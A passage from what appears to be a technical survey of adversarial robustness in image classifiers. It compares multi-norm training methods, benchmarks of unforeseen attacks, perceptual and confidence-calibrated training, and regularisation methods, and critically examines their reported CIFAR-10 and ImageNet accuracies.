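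Extreme-norm training is 1.6 points behind max but much faster. An epoch took 160 seconds, compared with 151 for L∞ training, 306 for multi steepest descent, 466 for max and 479 for avg. Choosing a norm at random is just as fast, and scores two points lower than extreme-norm training on the union but two points higher on clean images. In experiments with many kinds of attack, Wang and colleagues also found that favouring the stronger attacks often lowers clean accuracy.

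Starting from a network that is already robust under one norm saves even more time. Three epochs of extreme-norm training, about eight minutes, raised the union accuracy of an L∞-trained 18-layer network from 7.7% to 42.2%, nearly the same as full training achieves. A much larger network, previously trained with 500,000 extra images, went from 8.1% to 51.2%. The larger network's accuracy rose by 50 points under L1 and 11 under L2, but fell by 11 under L∞, from 65.6% to 54.3%.

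Fine-tuning the same large network on L1 attacks alone for a few epochs raised its accuracy under L1 attacks to 70.2%, but cut its accuracy under L∞ attacks by about half, to 33.9%.

### Noise in place of more attacks

*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) was the first paper to attack each batch in one randomly chosen norm. It also added a second network that learns what noise to add to the clean images. In each round, the method makes a trial update of the classifier on the noisy images and adjusts the noise to lower the trial classifier's loss on attacked images. It then updates the real classifier on the attacked images, with a penalty for differences between its predictions on the clean, noisy and attacked versions of each image.

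They used a smaller L1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8, with 8/255 for L∞ and 128/255 for L2. On a wide 28-layer network, their method had a union accuracy of 41.4% after 8.4 hours of training. Multi steepest descent had 42.7% after 16.7 hours, max 39.7% after 16.3 hours, and avg 34.1% after 16.9 hours. Their method had the highest average accuracy over the three norms, mainly because of its 65.4% accuracy under L1, but union accuracy depends on L∞, where it was two points behind multi steepest descent.

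The learned noise contributed little. Choosing the norm at random gave 35.0% on its own, adding the consistency penalty with plain random noise raised this to 40.6%, and the learned noise added another 0.8 points, about as much as results varied between runs.

Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying $\ell_{\infty}$ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*, kept ordinary L∞ training but added noise to the input before it reached the network. Every ten epochs, their method measures which pixels an L2 attack changes most and gives those pixels a larger share of a fixed total amount of noise. At test time, the classifier averages its predictions over many draws of noise. With radii of 0.031, 0.5 and 12, this added 14 to 20 points to the union accuracy of four L∞ training methods, which had scored about 15% to 20% without it. Training took only about 10% longer.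 Multi steepest descent scored 47% in the same comparison, but its original 50-step version took up to ten times as long as the single-attack methods.

In an ordinary network, L∞ and L1 perturbations spread over nearly all of the roughly 3,000 directions in input space. After TRADES training under L∞, perturbations in all three norms concentrated in about 250. Patil and colleagues attribute this concentration to a flatter decision boundary, on which attacks in different norms point in more similar directions.

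The smallest L∞ and L1 changes that cross a decision boundary can point in different directions even when the boundary is flat. In the toy classifier, which has a flat boundary, the smallest L∞ change moves both coordinates equally, while the smallest L1 change moves only one. In an image with thousands of coordinates, the two changes can differ much more. This may be why a flatter boundary gives L∞-trained networks some protection against L1 attacks, but not enough.

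### Keeping one robustness while learning another

Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, found that an L∞-trained network lost much of its L∞ robustness in the first epoch of fine-tuning, even on the training images. This happened with both L1 training and extreme-norm training. Their method has one part to limit this loss and another to protect clean accuracy.

The first part is called logit pairing. For each image, the program makes an L∞ and an L1 adversarial example and selects the images whose L∞ example the network still classifies correctly. With p∞ and p₁ as the predicted class probabilities for the two examples, the loss is

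L = L_max + λ · average of KL( p∞ ‖ p₁ ) over the selected images

L_max is the cross-entropy loss on the more damaging of the two examples. The second term penalizes differences between the two predictions, but only where the L∞ prediction is correct, because copying a wrong prediction would not help. For example, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 80% under L∞ and 30% under L1, the penalty is large.

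At other radii, a different pair of norms may conflict most. Jiang and Singh choose the two balls with the largest volumes. At radii of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, these are the L∞ and L1 balls, whose norms extreme-norm training also uses.

The second part, gradient projection, adds some ordinary training. In each epoch, the program trains one copy of the network on clean images and another on attacked ones, both from the same weights. Let gₙ and gₐ be the resulting changes to the weights of one layer. The layer's new weights are

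old weights + ½ · gₐ + ½ · max( cos(gₙ, gₐ), 0 ) · gₙ

If the cosine is 0.3, the layer receives 15% of the clean change. If the cosine is negative, clean training would work against robustness in that layer, so the program ignores the clean change there. The clean copy takes 6 seconds per epoch, and the attacked copy takes 78. When training used only L∞ attacks, gradient projection raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 84.2% to 84.5%.

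An 18-layer network trained from scratch with both parts reached a union accuracy of 44.6% and a clean accuracy of 81.2%, at radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. A smaller λ gave 44.0% and 82.1%, while max gave 44.0% and 80.4%. The gain in union accuracy over max is no larger than the variation between runs, so on small networks the method mainly improves clean accuracy and uses less compute than max, though more than extreme-norm training.

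Jiang and Singh got clearer results when they fine-tuned the large L∞-trained network. The table compares the two methods on all 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, at the same radii.

| Accuracy | Extreme-norm fine-tuning | RAMP fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 51.6% | 53.3% |
| L∞ | 54.4% | 54.7% |
| L1 | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| L2 | 76.7% | 74.6% |
| Clean | 89.6% | 90.6% |

RAMP gained 1.7 points on the union, although it did hardly any better under L∞ and L1 and somewhat worse under L2, so the gain must come from which images fail. With extreme-norm training, 2.8% of the images withstood the L∞ attacks but not all of the others, compared with 1.4% with RAMP. Logit pairing should have this effect, because it trains the network to classify the same images correctly under both attacks.

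### The scores of 2025 and 2026

Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, added a penalty on correlations between the network's weights. They derived the penalty from a bound on how far robust accuracy can fall between training and new data. In practice, they penalise large correlations between the outputs of the last layer's units, which makes ordinary adversarial training about 20% slower. They combined the penalty with RAMP at two sets of radii, both different from the usual set.

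The table shows union accuracy for 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with the smaller λ for RAMP throughout.

| Radii (L∞, L2, L1) | Extreme-norm | Max | RAMP | RAMP with S2O | Weakest norm for RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 55.4% | 56.4% | 59.1% | 59.9% | L1 |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 42.4% | 44.0% | 44.0% | not run | L∞ |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 25.5% | 35.6% | 37.1% | 37.5% | L2 |

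Changing the radii shifts RAMP's score by 22 points, far more than switching between RAMP and max does. A score of 59.9% at one set of radii therefore does not show an improvement over 53.3% at another. Jin and colleagues gained 0.8 and 0.4 points over RAMP, but they report only one figure for each setting, so the smaller gain could easily be chance.

In the last row, extreme-norm training reached 25.5% accuracy under L2 attacks, compared with 35.7% for max, which also trains on L2 attacks. L1 and L∞ robustness at these radii covers L2 changes of up to about 0.61, but the attacker may use changes of up to 1.5. The rule is not a precise limit, however. In the first row, the calculated coverage is only 0.31, yet extreme-norm training did slightly better than max under L2 attacks at 0.5.

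In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train a separate copy of the network for each norm and keep a running average of the copies' weights. Later in training, they regularly reset every copy to that average. They report a higher "union" accuracy, 55.7%, for an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 (L∞) and 128/255 (L2), but this is the average of 46.2% under L∞ and 65.1% under L2. The true union accuracy can't be higher than 46.2%, and they ran no L1 attacks.

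A method can get a high average by doing very well in the easier norm. In the same experiments, RAMP had a lower average of 52.0% but a higher L∞ accuracy of 48.3%. On a wider network, the method in *Generalist++* had both the higher average and the higher L∞ accuracy, with 53.3% under L∞ against 50.0% for RAMP. The paper's comparison with extreme-norm training is less reliable because that baseline scored 72.7% on clean images and 35.0% under L∞, while Croce and Hein had measured 81.9% and 43.0% for the same type of network.

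Progress on harder image sets has also been slow. In August 2026, *Robust CurveMoE*, which sends each image to a suitable mixture of expert networks, reported a true union accuracy of 18.2% on CIFAR-100. Multi steepest descent, then six years old, scored 15.2% in the same comparison. On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, the two methods scored 39.7% and 35.8%, respectively.

### How much of the gap is due to the conflict

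At the usual radii of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, most multi-norm networks on CIFAR-10 are least accurate under L∞ attacks, so L∞ accuracy usually limits union accuracy. A few fine-tuned networks score slightly lower under L1. If the norms did not conflict, a multi-norm network would match the L∞ accuracy of a network trained only for L∞, and the L1 and L2 attacks would not fool it on any additional images. The 18-layer network would then have a union accuracy of 48.1%. RAMP reached 44.6%, so the conflict lowers union accuracy by at most about 3.5 points, and it also lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

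The shortfall is larger for the large network. Its L∞ accuracy was 65.6% before fine-tuning, and specialists of the same size reach 70.2% under L1 and 81.7% under L2, so if robustness to the three norms did not conflict, union accuracy could reach 65.6%. RAMP's 53.3% is about 12 points lower. Some of that gap is probably avoidable, because the network was fine-tuned only briefly, and Croce and Hein found that union accuracy keeps rising with more epochs. The starting network also dates from 2020. The best L∞-trained defence in Talluri's audit scores 71.1% under L∞, and fine-tuning it might well give a higher union accuracy.

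The trade-off in these results looks milder than in Tramèr and Boneh's proof, where each point gained in one norm is a point lost in the other. The large network gained about 50 points under L1 and lost 11 under L∞, and RAMP kept its clean accuracy almost unchanged at 90.6%. Union accuracy is 37 points below clean accuracy, but most of that gap has little to do with combining norms, since 25 of those points were already lost when the network had to withstand only L∞ attacks.

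## Attacks that no one trained on

Multi-norm training prepares a network for attacks the defender chose in advance, but attackers can use others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) give the example of online advertisers who alter pixels in their ads to get past ad blockers trained on earlier ads. The paper introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that defenders are asked to leave out of training.

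### The benchmark of unforeseen attacks

The 2019 benchmark has six attacks. The L1, JPEG and elastic attacks are the ones that the same team used to study transfer between kinds of change. The other three draw something over the image and use gradients to choose the details:

- Fog adjusts the parameters of an algorithm that renders patches of fog.
- Snow adjusts the brightness and direction of individual snowflakes.
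- Gabor adjusts the kernels that produce a striped noise pattern.

The optimisation matters a great deal. Faint snowflakes chosen by the attack do more damage than heavy random snowfall.

An accuracy of 30% may be poor under a weak attack and excellent under a strong one, so the score compares each network with specialists:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies that training on this attack achieves at those sizes)

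If specialists reach 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%, and the tested network reaches 60%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, the score is 100 × 165/330 = 50. The overall score is the average of the scores for the six attacks.

The table gives results for 50-layer networks on 100 ImageNet classes, with radii on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Score under L∞ | Score on the six attacks |
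|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, radius 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| L∞, radius 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, radius 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, radius 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, radius 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, radius 2400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

L∞ training carries over to other attacks, and even the smallest radius more than doubles the score. Increasing the radius beyond 8 still improves the network's robustness to L∞ attacks but makes it worse against all the others. Someone who tested only with L∞ attacks would pick the network trained at 16 and miss this loss. L2 training does better than any L∞ training, and training on both norms at once adds only 0.2 points for twice the compute.

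Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues enlarged the benchmark in 2023 under the same title. It now has 19 attacks, eight of which form the core: JPEG, elastic, snow, Gabor, and four newer ones that overlay wood grain, shift colour channels in horizontal bars, draw coloured polygons, or pixelate parts of the image. The new score is the average accuracy under the eight core attacks at medium strength. On all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a 50-layer network scored 1.6% with ordinary training, 10.0% with L∞ adversarial training and 13.9% with L2 adversarial training.

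DINOv2, a large network pretrained on a huge collection of unlabelled images without adversarial training, had the highest score, 27.7%. Another modern network scored 19.2% even though its accuracy under L∞ attacks of radius 4/255 was zero. Low L∞ accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the score on other attacks. The comparison doesn't show that pretraining can replace adversarial training, because these networks are much larger than the 50-layer ones. On CIFAR-10, adding PixMix, which blends training images with patterned pictures, to L∞ training raised the score from 41.4% to 47.4% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 87.1%.

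### Training within a measure of visual similarity

Some changes that people hardly notice, such as a slight warp of the whole image, are enormous in every pixel norm. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) therefore replaces the norm with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure the distance between images.

LPIPS passes both images through the network and compares the activations in each layer. At every position it first scales the list of activations to length one. Activations of (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the distance between them is zero, while (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), at a distance of 0.28. After adjusting for the size of each layer, it joins all the lists into one long vector φ(x), and the distance is

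d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Perceptual adversarial training is ordinary adversarial training with the perturbation set d(x, x′) ≤ ε. There is no simple way to project an image back into this set, so the attack instead maximises

loss(x′) − λ · max( 0, d(x, x′) − ε )

The penalty is zero inside the set and grows steadily outside it. The version used in training skips the final projection, so it may end slightly outside the set. LPIPS can use a separate network, such as AlexNet, an older image classifier, or the classifier being trained.

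To check the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues showed people 2,800 pairs of images, one second per image, and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance computed using AlexNet.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for 50-layer networks. The radii are 8/255 for L∞ and 1 for L2. The warping attack shifts pixels slightly, and the recolouring attack changes colours across the image. The last column gives accuracy against the paper's own perceptual attack, which is not part of the union.

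| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Warping | Recolouring | Union | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of all four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own network | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

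Perceptual training had a higher union accuracy than training on the four attacks directly and took a quarter of the time. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a JPEG attack added, its union accuracy was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for L2 training and 0.5% for L∞ training. On CIFAR-10, perceptual training lowered L∞ accuracy by about 20 points and, in the AlexNet version, clean accuracy by 15 points.

These attacks may not have been unforeseen. Nearly every ImageNet image vulnerable to L2 or warping attacks was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, so the perturbations used in training seem to cover much of what the test used. This is a sensible defence, but it is closer to training on a broader set of perturbations than to generalising beyond the training set. The broader set also gives attackers more options. The perceptual attack cut the accuracy of the most robust networks to 9.8% on CIFAR-10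 and 2.4% on ImageNet.

### Rejecting doubtful inputs

Ordinary adversarial training trains a network to make confident predictions right up to the edge of the perturbation set, but does not constrain its behaviour beyond that. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) instead trains the network to lower its confidence as an attack moves an image further from the original. The classifier then rejects any input whose largest class probability is below a threshold.

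For a perturbation δ, the training target mixes the true label with equal probabilities for all K classes:

λ = ( 1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε) )¹⁰

target = λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class)

With ten classes and a perturbation of a tenth of the radius, λ is 0.35, and the target gives the true class 41% and each other class 6.5%. At half the radius, λ is only 0.001, so the target is almost uniform. Half of each batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. Stutz and colleagues hoped that a network trained to give low-confidence predictions at the full radius would also give them beyond it, including under other norms.

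This also eases the conflict when the radius reaches past the true boundary. A network allowed to make low-confidence predictions where the perturbation sets of two classes overlap can still classify the clean inputs of both correctly. The paper proves this for a case with only two points.

Rejection changes what "robust" means. With the threshold in place, the robust error is

(images that some allowed change turns into an accepted wrong answer) / (images with at least one accepted version in the perturbation set)

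If 950 of 1,000 images have an accepted version and an attack can get a wrong answer accepted for 380 of them, the error is 40%. A rejected attack counts as a success for the defence, so if a network rejected every altered image, its only errors would be its mistakes on clean ones, though an attacker could stop it from answering at all. Failing to answer may be fine where a person can check the rejected cases, but it is much less so for a car approaching a stop sign. Stutz and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the clean images it gets right.

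Standard PGD lowers the probability of the true class, which here mostly leads to rejection, so the attacker has to adapt too. The adapted attack maximises the largest probability of any wrong class. It keeps a step only if the step raises that probability, and otherwise tries a shorter one. Training also uses this attack.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. All three networks may reject inputs under attack, and the TRADES network is much larger than the other two.

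| Attack | PGD training | TRADES | Calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no rejection | 19.4% | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 59.9% | 43.5% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 90.3% | 81.0% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 98.3% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 98.0% | 96.9% | 58.8% |
| Any change to 10 pixels | 72.3% | 36.9% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 79.6% | 72.1% | 66.1% |

Calibrated training looks worse on the attack it trained on and far better on most others, but its reported L2 error is too low to be right. At a radius of 0.03, the corners of the L∞ ball are only 1.66 from the image in L2 distance, so the L2 ball of radius 2 contains the whole L∞ ball, and an L2 attacker could use every change that worked under L∞. Even allowing for the rejected images, the true L2 error must be at least about 65%, but the measured error is only 52.2%. The same contradiction appears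 on the SVHN house-number images, where the errors are 39.1% under L∞ and 29.0% under L2.

So the L2 attacks missed many adversarial examples. Training makes the probabilities almost flat near the edge of the L∞ ball, which probably leaves gradient-based attacks little gradient to follow. On SVHN, the strongest single attack run also missed many, producing an error of 23.6% when all 84 runs together produced 39.1%. For a network trained on equal shares of clean and PGD images, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take the larger gap as a sign that their network is harder to break, but when each new run keeps finding errors that the others missed, more runs would probably find more.

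### A bound on the loss from unforeseen attacks

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when robustness to a training set of perturbations, S, should carry over to a larger set, T, that contains it. Their answer depends on how far the network's features move under attack. For a feature extractor h, they define the variation over a perturbation set N as

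V(N) = average over images of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂, with x₁ and x₂ both in N

Let L_S and L_T be the average worst-case losses over the two sets. The bound is

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(T)

There must be a limit, ρ, on how fast the loss can change with the network's output, and a limit, σ, on how fast the output can change with the features.

The defender doesn't know T and so can't measure V(T). The bound is therefore useful only with an expansion function, which is an increasing function s with s(0) = 0 and V(T) ≤ s(V(S)) for every feature extractor that training might produce. Reducing the variation on known attacks then also lowers the limit for unknown ones. The paper proves that such a function exists for linear features and norm balls, as long as the features don't respond enormously more to some directions than to others. It also shows that none exists when S contains only the clean image,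 because V(S) is then zero for every network, whatever the network does on other images.

The toy classifier with weights (3, 4) can illustrate this if we treat its score as the only feature. Suppose training uses L∞ changes of up to 0.1, and the attacker can also use L2 changes of up to 0.2.

1. An L∞ change moves the score by at most 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 either way, so V(S) = 1.4.
2. An L2 change moves it by at most 5 × 0.2 = 1 either way, so V(T) = 2.
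3. The loss ln(1 + e^(−s)) never changes faster than the score s, so ρ = σ = 1, and the bound allows a rise of 2.
4. For an input with score 1, the worst loss is 0.55 under L∞ (score 0.3) and 0.69 under L2 (score 0). The actual rise is 0.14.

For any other weights, V(T) is at most twice V(S), because the Euclidean length of the weights can't exceed the sum of their absolute values. The expansion function is therefore s(v) = 2v. In this example, the bound holds but is 14 times too large, and Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal warn that it can be loose in practice.

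Another difficulty is that the bound limits a loss, and a smaller gap in loss need not mean more correct answers under attack. For example, halving the weights and the constant b halves both variations but leaves the boundary and every margin unchanged. The usual adversarial loss discourages this shrinking during training.

Variation regularisation adds λ · V(S) to the adversarial loss and uses PGD to find the two points furthest apart in feature space. The features are the logits in most experiments. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy for 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks under the training attack (8/255 for L∞ or 0.5 for L2). The other attack columns count an image only if it also withstands the training attack. The union covers L∞ at 12/255, L2 at 1, warping and recolouring. Warping and recolouring use separate attacks.

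| Training | Clean | Training attack | Warping | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L∞ with variation penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L2 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2 with variation penalty | 85.2% | 67.4% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

The penalty lowered the L∞-trained network's accuracy on clean images by ten points. Adding it to perceptual training raised clean accuracy by about a point, and raised accuracy under the perceptual attack from 9.8% to 30.8%.

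Most of the gain in the table comes from the warping attack, whose allowed perturbations don't form a norm ball, so the theorem for linear features doesn't cover it. For L∞ and L2, the team measured both variations in 315 saved networks per training norm and could draw a fairly flat line above all the points. This is decent evidence, though not proof, that an expansion function exists for networks like these.

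### Shortest changes and generated images

Ding and colleagues' max-margin training uses the shortest perturbation that flips each image's label, so the network has no single radius to fit. That should help against larger attacks in the same norm. It is less clear why it would help in other norms, where the shortest perturbation can point in a different direction.

Generative models can make changes that no pixel norm describes, such as a different hairstyle. They turn a short code into an image, and an attack can search for a small change to the code that fools the classifier. Training on the resulting images would cover a very different set of perturbations. Kaufmann and colleagues left these attacks out of their benchmark because such attacks are often unstable and the size of the change is hard to limit.

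Generative models can also supply more training images. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, L∞ training at 8/255 scored 41.5%. With a generated training set a thousand times larger and a radius of 4/255, the score was 51.5%. The two runs differ in radius as well as data, so the extra images may not account for all of the improvement.

### Adapting to each new attack

A defender could also accept that some attacks will be unforeseen and repair the network after they appear. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) study this approach in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. The network should have some robustness to a new attack when it appears, recover within a set time, and keep its robustness to older attacks. Plain fine-tuning fails to preserve robustness to older attacks, much as Croce and Hein's L∞-trained network lost half its L∞ accuracy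 after fine-tuning on L1 alone.

Their theorem compares any two attacks, with perturbation sets C₁ and C₂, and neither set has to contain the other. With n sample images and probability at least 1 − p,

L₁ − L₂ ≤ M₁ · (R₁ + R₂) + M₂ · √( ln(2/p) / (2n) )

L₁ is the larger of the two losses. R₁ and R₂ are the largest distances that the two attacks can move an image's logits from their clean values, averaged over images. M₁ limits how fast the loss changes with the logits, and M₂ is the largest possible loss. With M₂ = 1, 10,000 images and p = 0.05, the last term is only 0.014, so the logit distances matter most.

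The theorem's conditions don't suit the usual losses well. Cross-entropy has no general upper limit, so M₂ may be very large. A loss that is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for an error has a clear limit, but it jumps at the decision boundary, so no finite M₁ exists. The theorem is therefore more useful as a reason for the penalty than as a prediction of accuracy.

The penalty is λ times the logit distance R for the attack in use, which the program estimates with a single attack step. It resembles the penalty in TRADES but uses the Euclidean distance between logits instead of a divergence between probabilities. The team applied it in the initial training (100 epochs) and in each later round of fine-tuning (10 epochs).

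On CIFAR-10, the attacks were introduced in the order L2, warping, L∞, recolouring. After L2 training, and before any training on warping, accuracy under warping was 2.1% without the penalty and 48.2% with it. Fine-tuning on warping alone then cut L2 accuracy from 69.7% to 45.5% without the penalty, and from 69.8% to 62.2% with it. When L∞ came next, accuracy under warping fell from 54.5% to 11.2% without the penalty, and from 61.5% to 47.3% with it.

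Training on the new attack alone was still not enough, because the network forgot too much. The table shows the results after all four attacks. "Sampling" means that each batch uses one known attack, favoring attacks on which the network does badly, as in extreme-norm training.

| Procedure | Clean | Average of four | Union | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the newest attack | 90.4% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
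| The same, with penalty | 90.5% | 46.0% | 19.2% | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning with sampling | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| The same, with penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| Fine-tuning on the worst known attack | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Training from scratch on the worst attack | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

Adding the penalty to sampling raised union accuracy by 5.5 points, but fine-tuning on the worst known attack did slightly better without a penalty, in the same total time. The penalty's practical advantage is faster repair, because most of the extra time is spent on the initial training. Each repair with sampling and the penalty took 2.9 to 3.5 hours, compared with 4.0 to 8.5 hours for the worst-attack method. On CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch gave better results than this kind of adaptation.

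### Do known attacks stand in for new ones?

All of these methods did well on attacks left out of training, but their designers knew about those attacks. Warping dates from 2018 and recolouring from 2019, and perceptual training, variation regularisation and continual training were all tested on both. A researcher who tries several versions of a method and publishes the one that handles warping best has fitted the method to warping, even if the training set contained no warped images.

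Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues also tested penalised networks on the CIFAR-10 versions of the eight core attacks in the enlarged benchmark. The results look much less favourable when averaged separately for the familiar attacks and for these eight. No network in this table was fine-tuned.

| Training | Warping | Recolouring | Average of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.8% | 33.7% | 49.6% |
| L2 with variation penalty | 13.4% | 49.0% | 52.5% |
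| L2 with logit-distance penalty | 17.4% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| L∞ | 6.3% | 56.3% | 51.4% |
| L∞ with variation penalty | 19.0% | 62.1% | 51.9% |
| L∞ with logit-distance penalty | 19.5% | 61.0% | 51.3% |

The penalties added 5 to 17 points of accuracy under the two familiar attacks. Across the other eight, they added 2 or 3 points after L2 training and almost nothing after L∞ training. Accuracy under warping started near zero, so greater room for improvement may explain some of the difference. Still, the 17-point gain under warping was a poor predictor of the gains under other attacks.

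Perceptual training can be checked in a similar way, because half of the eight core attacks appeared only after its publication, so its designers couldn't have tuned for them. On 100 ImageNet classes, Laidlaw and colleagues had reported an average accuracy of 46.4% on attacks left out of training, about 15 points above the best norm-trained network. On the enlarged benchmark, Kaufmann and colleagues measured 26.2% for perceptual training and 22.6% for the best norm-trained network. Adding variation regularisation to perceptual training raised its accuracy to 29.5%. Without that addition, perceptual training still led by 3.6 points, roughly a quarter of the original gap, though the two tests differ in attack strength and in how they compute the average.

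A gain on new attacks is an average over attacks that researchers found convenient to build, most of which are smooth enough for gradient methods and keep the image recognisable. A real attacker can choose whichever attack works. Union accuracy accounts for this by counting an image as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. Over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, the L2-trained network had a union accuracy of 0.1%, and the logit-distance penalty raised it to 5.9%. The best network, trained on L∞ with a penalty on random noise, reached 8.4%, although its average accuracy over the same attacks was 51.6%.
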